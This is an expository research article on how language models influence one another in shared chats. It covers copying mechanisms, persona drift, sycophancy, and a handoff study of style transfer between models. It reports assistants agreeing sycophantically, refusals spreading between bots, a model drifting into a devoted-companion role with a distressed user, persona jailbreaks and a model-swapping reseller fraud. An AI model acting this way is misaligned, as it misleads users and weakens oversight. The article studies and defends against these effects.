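# Contagion and non-independence when language models read each other's outputs

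## What does a model in a group chat read before it replies?

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces more text to follow it. Most people talk to one model at a time in a private conversation, but the technology also allows group conversations. In 2024, a project named Act I put models from Anthropic, Google and Meta into shared channels on the chat platform Discord with about 20 to 30 people, and let them all reply to one another. Its founder, who goes by ampdot, described the setup on the *Act I* page of Manifund, a site where projects raise money from donors.

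Each model in a group chat writes after reading what the others wrote, so a turn of phrase, a false claim or a whole manner of speaking can spread from one model to another. Contagion is a change in one model's output that comes from reading another model's output. It makes it harder to learn about the models by observing them. If five models agree, the observer may have five independent opinions, or one opinion that the other four repeated. To tell which, the observer first needs to know what text each model received before it wrote.

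### No memory between calls

A developer's software uses a model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns a reply. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change between requests, so no trace of the conversation remains in them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means the software sends the full conversation every time. OpenAI documents the same arrangement for its models and calls each request "independent and stateless". A conversation that looks continuous to the user is a series of separate requests, each a little longer than the one before.

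Both companies now also offer to store the conversation on their side. OpenAI's version lets the software send a pointer to the previous response instead of the old text, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input. Anthropic's version, in beta, keeps a thread for five minutes after its last request. With storage, the developer resends less text, but the model still reads the same text before it replies.

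The context is all the text that a model receives before it writes. Developers measure its maximum size, the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI lists a context window of 128,000 tokens, input and output together, for a 2024 version of its model GPT-4o.

According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier assistant turns in a request need not come from Claude, which matters more in group chats than in ordinary ones. A developer can write lines, label them as the assistant's, and include them in the request. The model has no record of its own to check them against, so its earlier turns are whatever the software has put under its label.

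### What the software puts in the context

On Discord, a model takes part through a bot, an automated account that posts the model's replies under some name. Anima Labs, a research institute in San Francisco, built *ChapterX*, a framework for running such bots, and is unusually open about what goes into each request. When something in the channel activates the bot, it collects the recent messages and sends them to the model. According to *Connectome Ecosystem*, Anima Labs' overview of its software, the bot fetches the context from Discord at every activation instead of keeping its own copy of the conversation.

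The history is the set of earlier messages that the software includes in the context. The system prompt is the standing instructions that come before the conversation, and it often gives the model a name and a role to play. According to Anthropic's guide, several recent Claude models also accept further system instructions partway through a conversation. One example configuration for ChapterX includes the latest 400 messages in the history, and a command lets a researcher choose the first and last messages instead. On long-running servers, it matters a good deal which messages are left out and what stored memories may bring back. A user can also switch the bot to a different model, without changing its name, by pinning a message in the channel.

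The same messages can form different contexts depending on how they are labeled. Anthropic trains its models on conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns, but a group chat might include three bots and four people. The common workaround is to label the bot's own messages as the assistant's and everyone else's as the user's, which gives people and other models the same label. Anima Labs objects that this reduces a group to two parties and discards the structure of the conversation. Its alternative is a plain transcript with the participant's name before each message, which the model continues from the point where its own name comes up.

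### The reply as a draw

All of this fits in one line. Write m for the model, s_m for its system prompt and h_t for the history at turn t. The reply at turn t is a draw from

P_m(reply | s_m, h_t)

that is, from the probabilities that model m assigns to every possible reply, given its instructions and the history. "Draw" is meant literally, since the same context usually yields different replies on different attempts. *Loom*, a tool by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, makes use of this. As *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes it, the tool sends a model one prompt, collects several continuations, and lets the user pick which of these branches to extend.

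After the draw comes the step that makes a group chat different from a stack of private conversations. The software adds the reply to the history:

h_(t+1) = h_t + reply_t

and every other model in the channel reads h_(t+1). The probability of a whole transcript, taking the people's messages as given, is then the product of the terms P_m(reply | s_m, h_t), one for each reply, with the right model in each. If the replies were independent of one another, the earlier replies would drop out of every term. They don't drop out, because the software puts them there. The randomness in each draw may well be fresh. The thing it is drawn from is not.

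In an invented example, three models, A, B and C, have system prompts that tell them to plan a museum visit. A first says that the museum closes at five, which is false. B proposes arriving at three so that they have two hours there. C agrees, in lower case and without punctuation, and suggests having lunch first. A then drafts a timetable that ends at five, and B reminds the others to collect the coats at ten to five.

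| Message | Writer | Earlier messages in the writer's history | Routes by which message 1 can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | – |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 |

By the end, all three models have contributed to five messages that assume the museum closes at five. Only the first was written by a model that had not yet read any of the others. When A writes message 4, its history contains its own mistake and two messages that build on it, with nothing to identify the mistake.

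The last column counts indirect influence. Message 1 can affect message 5 directly, because B reads it, or indirectly through any combination of the messages in between, such as by influencing message 2, which then influences message 3. There are eight routes in all, and the number doubles with each further message. If the software deletes message 1 just before B writes message 5, it closes only the direct route, because the other seven run through text that is still in the channel.

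These are routes by which one message *could* change another, but C might have suggested lunch whatever B had written. The formula shows what a reply is conditioned on but doesn't show how much each part affects it. Measuring that requires changing one message, keeping the rest fixed, and sampling again.

The order of messages on the screen can also mislead. On Act I, members could generate replies concurrently. If B and C had both started writing right after message 1, C would have written message 3 without reading message 2, which appears above it. Messages 2 and 3 would then share a source in message 1 but have no direct link. A screenshot of the channel would look the same whether or not C had read message 2. A log of what the software sent would show the difference, and ChapterX keeps one for every activation.

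### Base models and assistants

So far m has stood for any model, but these channels contain two kinds, and the history affects each differently. Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing to predict how text continues, which produces a base model. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* uses the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that only predicts how the document in its prompt continues, so users get a particular output by writing a document that would plausibly continue with it. Further training turns a base model into an assistant, the kind of model behind commercial chatbots, which answers a user's message with a message of its own.

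A base model processes a group chat as a transcript and predicts what the next speaker would write. Its persona, the character its replies present, comes mostly from the text in its context. An assistant model already has a persona from training, which the system prompt and chat history can then influence. Experiments have to determine how much they can change it.

It is hard to tell from the names on the screen whether a bot is an assistant model or a base model. Act I had a bot called Keltham, after a character in the online fiction *Project Lawful*, and another called Arago, after the French astronomer. When a reader asked what the bots ran on, ampdot answered that Keltham and a bot named January both ran on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic assistant model, and that the other characters used the base version of Meta's Llama 405B. So Keltham and January appeared in the channel as two members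 but were the same model, and Keltham and Arago looked like the same sort of bot although only Arago ran on a base model.

The boundary is not quite clean, either. ChapterX can give an assistant model the kind of transcript that suits a base model, ending with the assistant model's name, and have it continue from there. This technique is called prefilling because the software supplies the beginning of the reply. One of the goals listed on Act I's page is to study models without the usual assistant-style conversation template.

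### Where the question came from

Ampdot says Act I came out of work on an AI character meant to be pro-social, which ampdot thought would benefit from growing up among other AIs and not in a "sterile environment". Most evaluations put a fixed list of questions to a model, or have a researcher ask and an assistant answer. Manifund's page for the project calls such scenarios contrived and argues that, because future systems will meet one another in the open, someone should observe them doing so. Act I therefore treated people and bots as equal members, free to choose whom to answer and to come and go. It was invite-only and had filled Discord's limit of 50 bots per server. People were always present, since ampdot ran no unattended loops of models talking to models. The software kept each channel's history separate, but people could carry information between channels, and three or four of them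 were typically active across several threads on any given day.

The project produced mostly descriptions. The page reports refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet "infecting other agents", bots taking on each other's personalities, and bots on Claude 3 Opus identifying with one another as a single collective agent, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they shared a model. One participant commented that the project taught a lot about the models and "their personalities" that private chats don't bring out. These remarks nearly always attribute the behavior to a model (Sonnet refuses, Opus identifies, Gemini picks things up), but the evidence in each case is a reply in a channel whose history other models had helped to write.

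This is thin evidence, though the page was an appeal for funds and wasn't presented as a paper. It gives no counts and no comparison with the same models in other groups, and many of the warm comments under it are from donors. One sympathetic commenter, Ivan Vendrov, found the state of the research hard to follow and asked for fuller write-ups. Ampdot expected the project to produce 15 to 45 gigabytes of logs a day and wanted to archive them for later analysis, including quantitative analysis, but was still asking for money to build the system.

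Janus, by ampdot's account the most active human member of Act I, founded Anima Labs with Antra Tessera in 2025. The institute lists "model vs. persona dynamics" among its research topics. It still watches models in Discord channels, and has built a tool, Arc, that branches a conversation and samples many replies from the same point to see whether a response is stable. In *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), a friendly account of the wider community, the writer Cube Flipper says that its members interpret what models write quite directly and that critics have accused them of confirmation bias. Cube Flipper defends them by arguing that without such people nobody would have noticed that Claude 3 Opus had an outlier personality or asked why.

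Somebody does have to notice a behavior before anybody can measure it. But a member of a busy server sees Claude 3 Opus under one system prompt and after one particular history, written partly by other models and partly by people who had their own reasons for steering the conversation. Suppose, to take the report of the collective Opus, that four bots running on the model describe themselves as one being in the same channel over the course of an evening. The second bot had the first one's message in its context, and the fourth had the messages of all three before it. Is that four observations or one, and what would have to be kept separate for it to count as four? Does the behavior belong to Claude 3 Opus, or would another model placed in the same channel at the same moment have written much the same?

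## How does one model's text change what another model writes?

Suppose a fourth model, D, joins the museum chat after the fifth message. Its system prompt tells it to write formally and to check opening hours. D reads the five messages and replies, in lower case, "sounds good, coats at ten to five". It has copied a phrase and a style from the chat, accepted a false closing time, and followed neither instruction. The formula P_m(reply | s_m, h_t) is consistent with this reply but doesn't specify how the history produces it.

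At least four things could explain D's reply. D may have copied a string of words from an earlier message. It may have written what a participant in that kind of chat would probably write. Training may have made it tend to agree with whoever it is talking to. Or the system prompt may have influenced it less as the conversation grew. All four can affect a single reply, and their effects look much the same in the text.

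Researchers can separate the possible mechanisms by editing the history in a way that affects only one of them, or by intervening inside the model. The two usual interventions are ablation, which switches off a component, and steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). If the output then changes, the component or pattern was part of the cause. A theory that only fits the replies has weaker support, because a different mechanism could produce the same replies.

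### Copying a pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which move information from one place in a text to another through components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in the most information from those with the most weight. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines an induction head by a simple kind of copying. If the current token is *a*, and *a* occurred earlier with *b* after it, the head attends to that earlier *b* and makes *b* more likely to come next. Once D has written "ten to", such heads can find the same words in B's message and raise the probability of "five", which requires no knowledge of coats or museums.

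According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea of induction heads in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appear abruptly early in training, and that removing them eliminates most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its context alone.

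Later ablations support this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that had to learn from context to predict made-up token sequences. With the output of every induction head set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion became much less accurate. Zeroing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. This is good causal evidence, though the task is narrow and artificial.

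Copying depends on more than induction heads. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), all eight small open models had strong induction heads, and ablation indicated that these heads contribute to copying. But switching off the same layer's MLP block, which processes each position separately, reduced copying at least as much. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the top induction head. A model can also copy well with few induction heads. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a dedicated copying component reproduced random sequences better than ordinary models did, though they had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15.

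A model can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words and support tasks such as word translation. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

If contagion works by token-level copying, it should be as strong for a nonsense word as for a sensible one, and it should disappear if an experimenter rewords B's message to remove "ten to five". If D still gives the right time for the coats after the rewording, D may have copied the meaning, but several other explanations are possible.

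### Inferring what kind of text this is

Copying explains D's lower case less well, since D used it for words that C never wrote. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on how a base model continues a document. If the document opens with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, a plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write next. But the description is short, and the conversation soon adds to it or overwrites it, so the role changes as the conversation goes on. On this account, the other models' messages are evidence about what kind of chat this is, and so about how D would write in it.

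Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare it to a chatbot playing 20 questions that is supposed to think of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, then has the chatbot generate that answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Each reply narrowed the range of possible objects, but the chatbot hadn't chosen one at the start. They argue that a persona works the same way.

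A small invented calculation shows how far this could go. Assume there are two kinds of channel. In an ornate channel, 60 percent of messages are ornate, and in a plain channel 20 percent are. Before reading anything, the probability that this is an ornate channel is 0.2, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each ornate message is three times as likely in an ornate channel as in a plain one (0.6/0.2), so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds by 3. After three of them:

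odds = 0.25 × 3³ = 6.75

probability = 6.75 / (1 + 6.75) = 0.87

| Ornate messages read | Odds of an ornate channel | Probability of an ornate channel | Chance that the next message is ornate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The last column averages the two rates, 60 percent and 20 percent, weighting each by the probability of its kind of channel. A model that follows these numbers becomes about twice as likely to write an ornate message, even if it reuses no phrases.

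The calculation treats the three messages as separate pieces of evidence, but in a group chat they usually aren't. If the second and third writers were ornate only because they had read the first message, their messages add no evidence about the channel, and the right answer is 0.43. As an estimate of how these models write on their own, 0.87 is far too high. A high number may still be correct as a forecast of the next message, since its writer will also have read the first one.

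Real models do respond to a growing context in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, up to 128 questions already answered in the manner of a persona it would rarely adopt unprompted, such as a narcissist. Then they asked one more question and recorded the probability of an answer that matched the persona. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

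log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where b is the starting log odds, N the number of examples, γ the weight of the evidence and α a discount for examples that add less and less. The last term is for steering: m is how strongly the researchers pushed the activations toward the persona, and a is how much difference each unit of pushing makes. With an assumed α of 0.5, the three ornate messages in the example would raise the probability to 0.63 instead of 0.87.

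When log odds rise steadily, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. If the ornate channel starts at 0.01 instead of 0.2, with no discount, three messages bring it only to 0.21, but the next two take it to 0.71. A model whose training has made a persona unlikely could therefore read several messages with little visible effect and then change suddenly. Bigelow and colleagues found such curves, and their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results held out from the fitting. Steering shifted the curve sideways, so the model needed fewer examples to reach the same probability.

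The steering is causal evidence that activations linked to a persona affect the replies, and that their effect adds to that of the context as the formula predicts. It isn't evidence that the network carries out Bayes' rule. The formula has four adjustable numbers and fits averages over many replies, and induction heads could produce part of the effect.

Document inference makes two predictions that token copying doesn't. The text's influence should spread to features missing from the history, so an ornate channel should make archaic words more likely even if nobody has used one. The influence should also depend on what kind of text it appears to be. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report evidence on the second prediction in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a ready-made conversation in which the assistant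 comes to describe itself as a god and praises the spiritual power of chakras. Afterwards, the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99 to 95 percent. A pattern of activations that had separated true answers from false ones also reversed for the questions about chakras.

When Lampinen and colleagues instead put science-fiction stories in the context, including one about a language model that becomes conscious, the pattern shifted far less. Stories also give the model plenty of text to copy, so the difference is consistent with the model continuing a role that the conversation assigned to it. However, the stories and conversations weren't matched word for word, and the researchers say they haven't established the mechanism behind the shift or whether the shift causes the answers.

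### Agreeing with the other speaker

Copying and document inference should both occur in a base model. Assistants may also go along with what they read because of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe. The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to write the kind of reply people prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with whoever is asking. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

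In a group chat, an assistant's tendency to side with the user could extend to people's bots as well as people. If the software labels every other participant as the user, the assistant would also side with B and C.

Agreeableness should move a model toward stated opinions much more than toward a style. It could explain why D accepted the closing time, but it has little to do with the lower case. An experimenter could test this by removing only C's claim in one run and only C's style in another. The effect should also be weaker when the same sentence seems to come from a named participant in a transcript instead of from the user.

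Many studies have found that assistants tend to agree with users, but researchers dispute where this tendency, called sycophancy, comes from. Yang (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every major stage of their training on three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already present after pre-training and instruction tuning (learning from example conversations), before any training on human preferences. Preference training raised it in 4 of 9 cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Other evidence points the other way. For example, in a comparison of 17 models cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, alignment tuning made sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a mathematical account of how preference training could do this, but concedes that the earlier evidence is mostly observational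 and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

If Yang is right, part of what looks like trained agreeableness may come from the writing that models learn from, in which speakers often accept what was just said. Trained agreeableness would then be hard to distinguish from document inference, and comparing a base model with its assistant version would be a poor way to separate them. These studies also concern a user's opinions. Conformity experiments, in which the opinions come from other models, are closer to the case of D.

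### The fading system prompt

D was told to write formally but didn't. One possible reason is that each attention head's weights across the context add up to one, so any weight on new messages leaves less for the system prompt. A 200-token system prompt makes up 20% of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. Heads don't spread their weight evenly, and training can make a model favor its instructions, so the system prompt's share of attention may fall much less than these figures suggest.

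Li and colleagues found that models lost much of a persona set in the system prompt within a few turns, as summarized in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues attributed this to "attention decay", a drop in the model's attention to the system prompt. A drop in attention as the persona fades is only correlational evidence. The causal test is to artificially raise the attention again and check whether the persona comes back.

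If D's system prompt were simply fading, D would become less formal, but it would return to its own default style rather than write like C. The length of the added text should also matter more than its content, so a long stretch of neutral text should weaken the instructions about as much as an equally long stretch of lower-case chat. Repeating the system prompt near the end should restore them. Experiments that track how well models follow instructions over many turns can test both predictions.

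Conversation length can't fully explain why personas drift, though. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns with a model that had no system prompt, so any drift could not come from instructions losing their influence. The model stayed close to its usual persona throughout conversations about coding, but moved far from it in conversations of similar length about its own nature or with a user in emotional distress.

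### What holds a model in its default persona

To measure that movement, Lu and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as lawyer and leviathan. They averaged each model's activations over its replies in each role, and did the same for replies it gave as itself. The assistant axis is the average for the model as itself minus the average over all the roles it fully played. In all three models, this axis lines up closely with the main direction in which the roles differ.

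Steering the models along the axis changes their behavior. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Pushing the models toward the assistant end made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks, which here are prompts that assign the model a harmful character to get it to answer harmful requests.

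Steering base models toward the assistant end of the axis also made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants. Assistant training therefore seems to build its persona partly from helpful human characters that the model had already learned from text, much as the role-play account suggests. The model is well practiced in this role but can still take on others.

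Another language model (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) played the user in the conversations, which ran for up to 15 turns. Its purpose was to imitate human users, but the experiment was also a case of one model's text changing another's persona. The content of the latest user message alone accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what it has just read, though they note that the latest message is itself a product of the conversation so far.

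The models changed without becoming more like their partners. In one case study, a user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen, which gradually took on the role of a devoted companion and promised, "I will be with you forever". Contagion can therefore occur without making two models more alike, and an observer who looks only for resemblance would miss it.

To test whether the position on the axis matters for what a model does, Lu and colleagues kept it from falling too low. At several layers of the network, they replaced the activations h by

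h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is a minimum. Above the minimum nothing changes, and below it the formula adds back just enough to reach τ. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages, the models stayed more measured.

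Of the recent work on personas, this comes closest to showing a cause inside the model that a conversation can act on. Lu and colleagues acknowledge its limits. None of the three models was a frontier model or had training in step-by-step reasoning, the users were simulated, and a single linear axis probably misses part of a persona. The work also leaves open how a message moves the model along the axis. Attention heads must carry the information from the message to the reply, but nobody has traced that path in a group chat.

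### A model's own words and another's

So far it hasn't mattered which of the five messages D might have written itself. A transformer receives the whole history as one sequence of tokens, but some of those tokens label the speaker, such as a user or assistant role marker or a name at the start of a line. A model can learn to continue text differently depending on the label, because in most conversations it learned from, one speaker's lines resemble that speaker's earlier lines more than the other person's.

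*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) gave models the first five turns of a dialogue between two people and had them write the next turn as one of the speakers. On most measures of style, the replies were closer to that speaker's earlier turns than to the other speaker's. It is still unclear whether models keep to such roles in an open-ended conversation, where they have no existing speaker to imitate.

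A model also tends to stick to its own earlier claims. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another language model and asked for a final answer. Sometimes Gemma could see its first answer, and sometimes they replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. When its first answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or carried no information, Gemma never changed its answer. Gemma may have kept its first answer because it was labeled as its own, or only because it was there to copy. Crediting the same answer to another participant would distinguish these explanations.

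Advice that contradicted the first answer had a strong effect in the other direction. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence with what Bayes' rule would give for advice of the stated accuracy, and found that the model gave too much weight to disagreement relative to agreement. A model in a group chat may therefore hold too firmly to a claim under its own name until another participant objects, and then abandon it too easily. Neither plain copying nor a simple rule of agreeing with everyone would explain both behaviors.

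The role label on a text seems to affect a model more than who wrote the text. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations to Gemma in which another writer had written the assistant's lines, Gemma's internal representations shifted much as they did in a conversation it had produced. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representations shifted back and forth each time the speaker changed.

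This matters on servers where an operator can switch the model behind a bot without changing the bot's name. If a new model replaces A in the museum chat, and the software labels A's earlier messages as the new model's own, the false closing time will appear to be something the new model said. If the new model behaves as Gemma did when its first answer was in view, it may be slow to give up that claim.

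## Does writing style pass from model to model?

Switching the model behind a bot is also a good way to study style. At the switch, or handoff, the new model continues from replies the old model wrote. The old model never reads what comes next, so any influence runs in one direction. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) used handoffs for the best-controlled test so far of whether models pick up each other's style.

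Tian studied the question because it bears on a type of fraud. Some companies resell access to commercial models at a discount, and a dishonest reseller could answer the first few messages with the model the customer is paying for and the rest with a cheaper one. The later messages cost the most because the software resends the whole conversation each time. In Tian's eight-turn dialogues, switching models after turn 4 cut the bill by 52 to 61 percent. After the switch, the cheaper model writes more like the expensive one, which makes the change harder for a customer to notice from the writing.

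### The handoff experiment

Tian measured style with three source classifiers, which learn from examples to tell which model wrote a text. All three learned from replies by the same 11 models. The first uses short sequences of words and characters, and the second uses 43 features of style, such as length and punctuation. The third, a neural classifier, starts from a language model and learns its own features.

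The conversations began with 200 requests from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A small model wrote the user's later messages before any of the tested models had run, so every model received the same user messages. Each model first completed all eight turns alone. For a handoff, Tian kept one model's first four replies and had a second model write the rest. Tian mainly compared the second model's reply at turn five, its first after the handoff, with its reply to the same message in the conversation it had completed alone.

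Tian first identified possible causes of the change in an exploratory stage, then preregistered the hypotheses by writing them down before generating the data to test them. The tests covered 140 requests and ten pairs of models. In every pair, the earlier author was either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

On average, the handoff moved the neural classifier's score for the earlier author up by 6.52 logits, with a 95 percent interval of 5.93 to 7.11. A logit is a unit for probabilities on a different scale, the natural logarithm of the odds:

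logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Adding 6.52 logits multiplies the odds by e^6.52, or about 680. Whether that makes a model's reply hard to tell from Sonnet's depends on the probability the classifier assigned to Sonnet before the shift. If that probability was 1 in 1,000, it rises to about 40 percent. If it was one in a million, it stays below 1 in 1,000, too low to mistake the reply for Sonnet's.

Tian counted a second model's reply as detected if it scored lower for the earlier author than 95 percent of that author's own replies. The table gives the share of replies detected at turn 5 by the neural classifier and by the one that uses word and character sequences. Haiku and Luna are cheaper models from the same companies as Sonnet and Sol. The classifiers' training data included no examples of MiniMax.

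| Earlier author → second model | Neural: own dialogue | Neural: after handoff | Sequences: own dialogue | Sequences: after handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet → Haiku | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Sonnet → DeepSeek | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Sonnet → MiniMax | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Sol → DeepSeek | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Sol → Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Sol → MiniMax | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

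The neural classifier failed to identify nearly half of Haiku's replies when they followed Sonnet's, but it still identified almost all of DeepSeek's and Luna's when they followed Sol's. DeepSeek's writing had changed too, since the simpler classifier's detection of it after Sol fell by almost half, although the neural classifier had enough other evidence to identify it.

Some of that evidence survives even in the harder cases. When Tian added replies written after handoffs to the classifier's training examples, detection of DeepSeek after Sonnet recovered from 0.72 to 0.83. Haiku improved only from 0.54 to 0.62, and MiniMax stayed at 0.55. DeepSeek evidently keeps some of its own habits while imitating Sonnet, and a classifier can learn them from such examples. Tian's own remedy, a test called LINEUP, compares a reply with fresh replies from the claimed model on the same history.

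### What in the history changes the style

The shift of 6.52 logits could have causes other than style passing between the models. The second model may have responded to the points Sonnet made or to its bulleted lists. The shift may also have come from the absence of the second model's own writing, since the comparison dialogue contained four of its replies. To separate these possibilities, Tian rewrote the first four replies and left the fifth user message unchanged.

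In one version, another model restated Sonnet's replies in its own words. This reduced the shift by 2.73 logits, to roughly 3.8, when GPT-6 Luna did the restating, and by 4.33 logits, to roughly 2.2, when a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did it. The remaining shifts are approximate because Tian excluded faulty paraphrases separately in each condition. If only the content of the replies mattered, restating them should have changed little.

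Having the second model restate the replies reduced the shift by 3.61 logits in the open models that Tian ran locally. This result is ambiguous because a model may continue more easily from its own text.

The best evidence comes from replies that a third model rewrote. The second model's style then moved toward the third model's by 1.96 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 7. Neither the original author's wording nor the second model's preference for its own text would explain this shift. Tian and another researcher checked a sample of the paraphrases and estimated that 6 to 18 percent of them lost important content. Under a stricter rule that also excluded short paraphrases, the shift was 1.14 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 3.

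This is much less than 6.52. One reason may be that a rewritten reply is a weak sample of the rewriter's style, since it still follows the original's order and emphasis. An experiment that Tian had to abandon fits this explanation. Two models edited replies to match the style of reference passages, but versions meant to sound like different models ended up at most 1.5 logits apart, whereas the originals differed by 15 to 24. The edits drifted toward the editors' own styles. So the direction of the effect is well supported, but the evidence doesn't justify crediting all 6.52 logits to style.

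Part of the shift is formatting. Models differ in how much they use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. Removing Markdown from the history reduced the shift by 63 percent when the second model was Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, but by only 23 percent for local models. Haiku's wording already seems to resemble Sonnet's closely, so formatting makes up more of the difference between them.

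Tian also checked whether the second model was just repeating phrases. Only 1.3 percent of the eight-token sequences in DeepSeek's replies also occurred in the history, and the shift was the same after Tian masked those sequences. That rules out long quotations as the cause, at least for DeepSeek. The test can't rule out copying of shorter phrases such as "ten to five", single words, punctuation or the habit of opening with a heading.

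The second model might instead become less like itself without becoming more like any particular model. To test this, Tian had the classifier predict, from the second model's reply alone, which of ten models had written the history. It was right 30 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. The reply therefore carries some information about which model wrote the history, but usually not enough for the classifier to identify it.

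### How long the change lasts

Six turns after the handoff, the shift was still 6.24 logits. Tian also says it fell during the first turn or two and then stayed above zero up to turn 12, so the two averages alone don't show how it declined. The effect carries over when the user moves to an unrelated task, but it is much smaller, at 1.48 logits. Most of the local models showed little of it on a new task.

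The first four replies are still in the context at turn 10, so this persistence requires no lasting change in the model. When Tian replaced those replies after the handoff with the second model's own restatements, most of the lasting shift disappeared for local models. Some of the remaining shift could come from the second model's first replies after the handoff, which the original replies had influenced and which also stay in the context.

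Tian estimated that the last reply before the handoff accounts for 32 percent of the shift in local models and 41 percent in models reached through an API. If all four replies contributed equally, the last one would account for 25 percent. One preregistered claim in this part of the study, about the last reply's share in the API models, failed its test. Recent text may well count for more, but the experiment doesn't establish this for the API models.

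The shift reappeared in four pairs of models that Tian had held back, where it ranged from 4.16 to 9.72 logits. It was less stable with messages from real users. In one pair, where Mistral took over from the open model OLMo, the shift was 2.35 logits with real users and 8.06 with scripted ones. The real users had been replying to ChatGPT, so their messages didn't always fit the new conversation, which may have weakened the effect. Another possible explanation is that the scripted dialogues exaggerate it.

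The main limitation in applying the handoff findings to group chats is how the text is labeled. In a handoff, the software presents the earlier replies as the second model's own. On most servers, another bot's messages appear under that bot's name, and a model may imitate them much less.

### When the text belongs to the other speaker

Linguists have studied that second situation in people for decades. When speakers adjust their language to each other, linguists call it accommodation, and when this makes the speakers sound more alike, they call it convergence. People do this mostly without noticing, and models might do it too.

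As the previous section noted, *Do language models accommodate their users?* found that a model continuing a human dialogue writes most like the speaker it replaced, but the other speaker also affects its writing. The study tested 16 models on everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. In 79.2 percent of the comparisons, the models' replies reused significantly more words from the preceding message than the original human replies did, and in 62.5 percent they matched its length more closely. On most measures, base models adapted to the other speaker more than assistants did.

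A measure of similarity can suggest influence where there is none. The largest Llama base model used few quantifiers, words such as "some", whatever it had read. Only 27 percent of the human messages contained any, so the model appeared to match its partner closely without being influenced by the messages.

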